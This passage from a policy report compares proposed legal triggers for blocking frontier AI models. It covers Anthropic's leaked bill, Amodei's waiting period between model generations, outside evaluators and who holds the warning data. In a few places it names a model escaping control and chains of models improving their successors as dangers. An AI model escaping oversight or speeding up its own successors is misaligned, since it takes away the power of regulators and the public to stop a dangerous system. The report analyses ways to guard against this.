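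Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its unusually complete trigger. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

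Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The figures match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them mainly to define what companies must assess and report. A threshold for blocking a release has to work before anyone is hurt. A court would have to find that a disaster of that size was imminent, which may be impossible to prove about a model that nobody outside the company has used. The lawyer Charlie Bullock also criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators, who would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

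### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published principles for a federal law that answer some of these objections. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
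- Government agencies, or outside testers whom they license, would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Evaluators with the access of an employee would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at large banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or release a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

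*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the last of these triggers as "certain capability thresholds", without numbers. Amodei has credited OpenAI with a new way to measure capability based on perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Such a measure is easier to calculate than the danger a model poses, but like the amount of computation used in training, it is only a rough guide to that danger.

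The waiting period has a much clearer trigger, because the end of a training run is a definite event and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. This would limit a chain of models improving one another to about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. While companies take months to build each generation, the wait would slow them only moderately, since their staff could keep using older models. It would become a hard limit if AI cut that time to a few weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears.

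Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 links a year. The wait applies to research on making future models more capable, not to safety or security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead, but a law would delay its American competitors equally.

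The wait would still need a definition of "significant" improvement, because a company might make many small improvements that each fall short of it and never have to wait. Safety research and capability research also overlap, so evaluators would have to judge which one a team was doing.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Who decides | Action | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation framework | Reported incidents | One of three dangers, or severe harm that needs containing across borders | An assessor | International coordination | Who the assessor is and what coordination involves |
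| Automatic emergency powers | Not chosen | Not chosen | Nobody, once the conditions are met | Data requests, temporary restrictions, contact with other governments | The trigger itself |
| Shared if-then plans | Breach of a red line | For negotiation | The institutions and companies that agree to the plan | Threat reports, shutdowns, patches | The red lines |
| Loss-of-control planning | Warning signs in models | None yet | Developers and governments | Escalation and containment | The definition, the threshold and who leads |
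| Anthropic's leaked draft | Risk from weapons, cyberattacks or escape | Imminent, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal court | Block release or use | How likely the harm must be |
| Amodei's capability limits | Tests of capability and safety | Not set | Agencies or licensed testers | Block training or release | The thresholds and any right of appeal |
| Amodei's waiting period | End of training | A "significantly" more capable model | Nobody, once the model qualifies | 60 to 90 days without using it to improve successors | What counts as significant |

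### Setting thresholds too early

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, partly because its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Nine months later, its chief executive asked Congress to put thresholds into law. A government tester would face the same ambiguous evidence but would not lose customers by concluding that a model was too dangerous, so the two positions are less inconsistent than they seem.

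A threshold in a statute is much harder to correct, however. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and Congress could hardly revise a law that often. People also tend to reuse early figures for purposes they do not suit, as Anthropic did when it put California's figures in its draft. Gomez and colleagues argue that triggers cannot work until there are agreed definitions and data.

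Waiting for good definitions is risky because an emergency may come first. Congress could specify who decides, what actions they can take and how soon they must decide, and let an agency set the numerical thresholds and review them every few months. That would give the agency considerable power, but it would at least have to publish its thresholds, so others could criticise them.

### Misuse of the powers

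An official who can halt a company's main product can also use that power to punish or extort the company. Chatham House therefore wants courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency to limit any emergency powers. Anthropic's draft requires a court order, perhaps because of the company's own experience. The government had threatened Anthropic under the Defense Production Act and then made it withdraw two models, all within four months.

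The June order also shows that the government can already stop a model without a published threshold. A new law with a clear trigger could restrain officials as well as prompt them to act, but only if it prevented them from using older, vaguer powers instead. Anthropic's draft would have done this by barring other agencies from suspending models. Amodei's principles, as summarised, do not address this.

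Some critics worry more about companies than about officials. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay, from September, by asking whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The November plan gives more of the decisions to government. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the plan's provisions for letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause, but considers even Anthropic's current safety standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a law modelled on Anthropic's current practices would set its thresholds too high.

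### Who holds the data

All these triggers depend on information that companies control. Developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and they have the least reason to report it, a problem Gomez and colleagues call *detection asymmetry*. Outsiders may see the harm without being able to trace it to a model. A duty to report fails if the trigger is harm, because a developer that knows its model weights were stolen may never learn what the thief did with them.

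Embedded evaluators would help because they could see a danger when the developer does. However, having access does not guarantee that they would act, as the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank showed. Evaluators need a clear duty to report, and someone outside the company must be required to respond by a deadline.

Some dangers never show up in a developer's data. Gomez and Machado note that the Russian influence campaigns in the test left no signal in any developer's systems; intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered them. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, often no company is watching. Chatham House suggests that third parties monitor AI systems from outside by looking for unusual patterns in their output. This would reveal only part of what happens, but it would not depend on a company's willingness to report.
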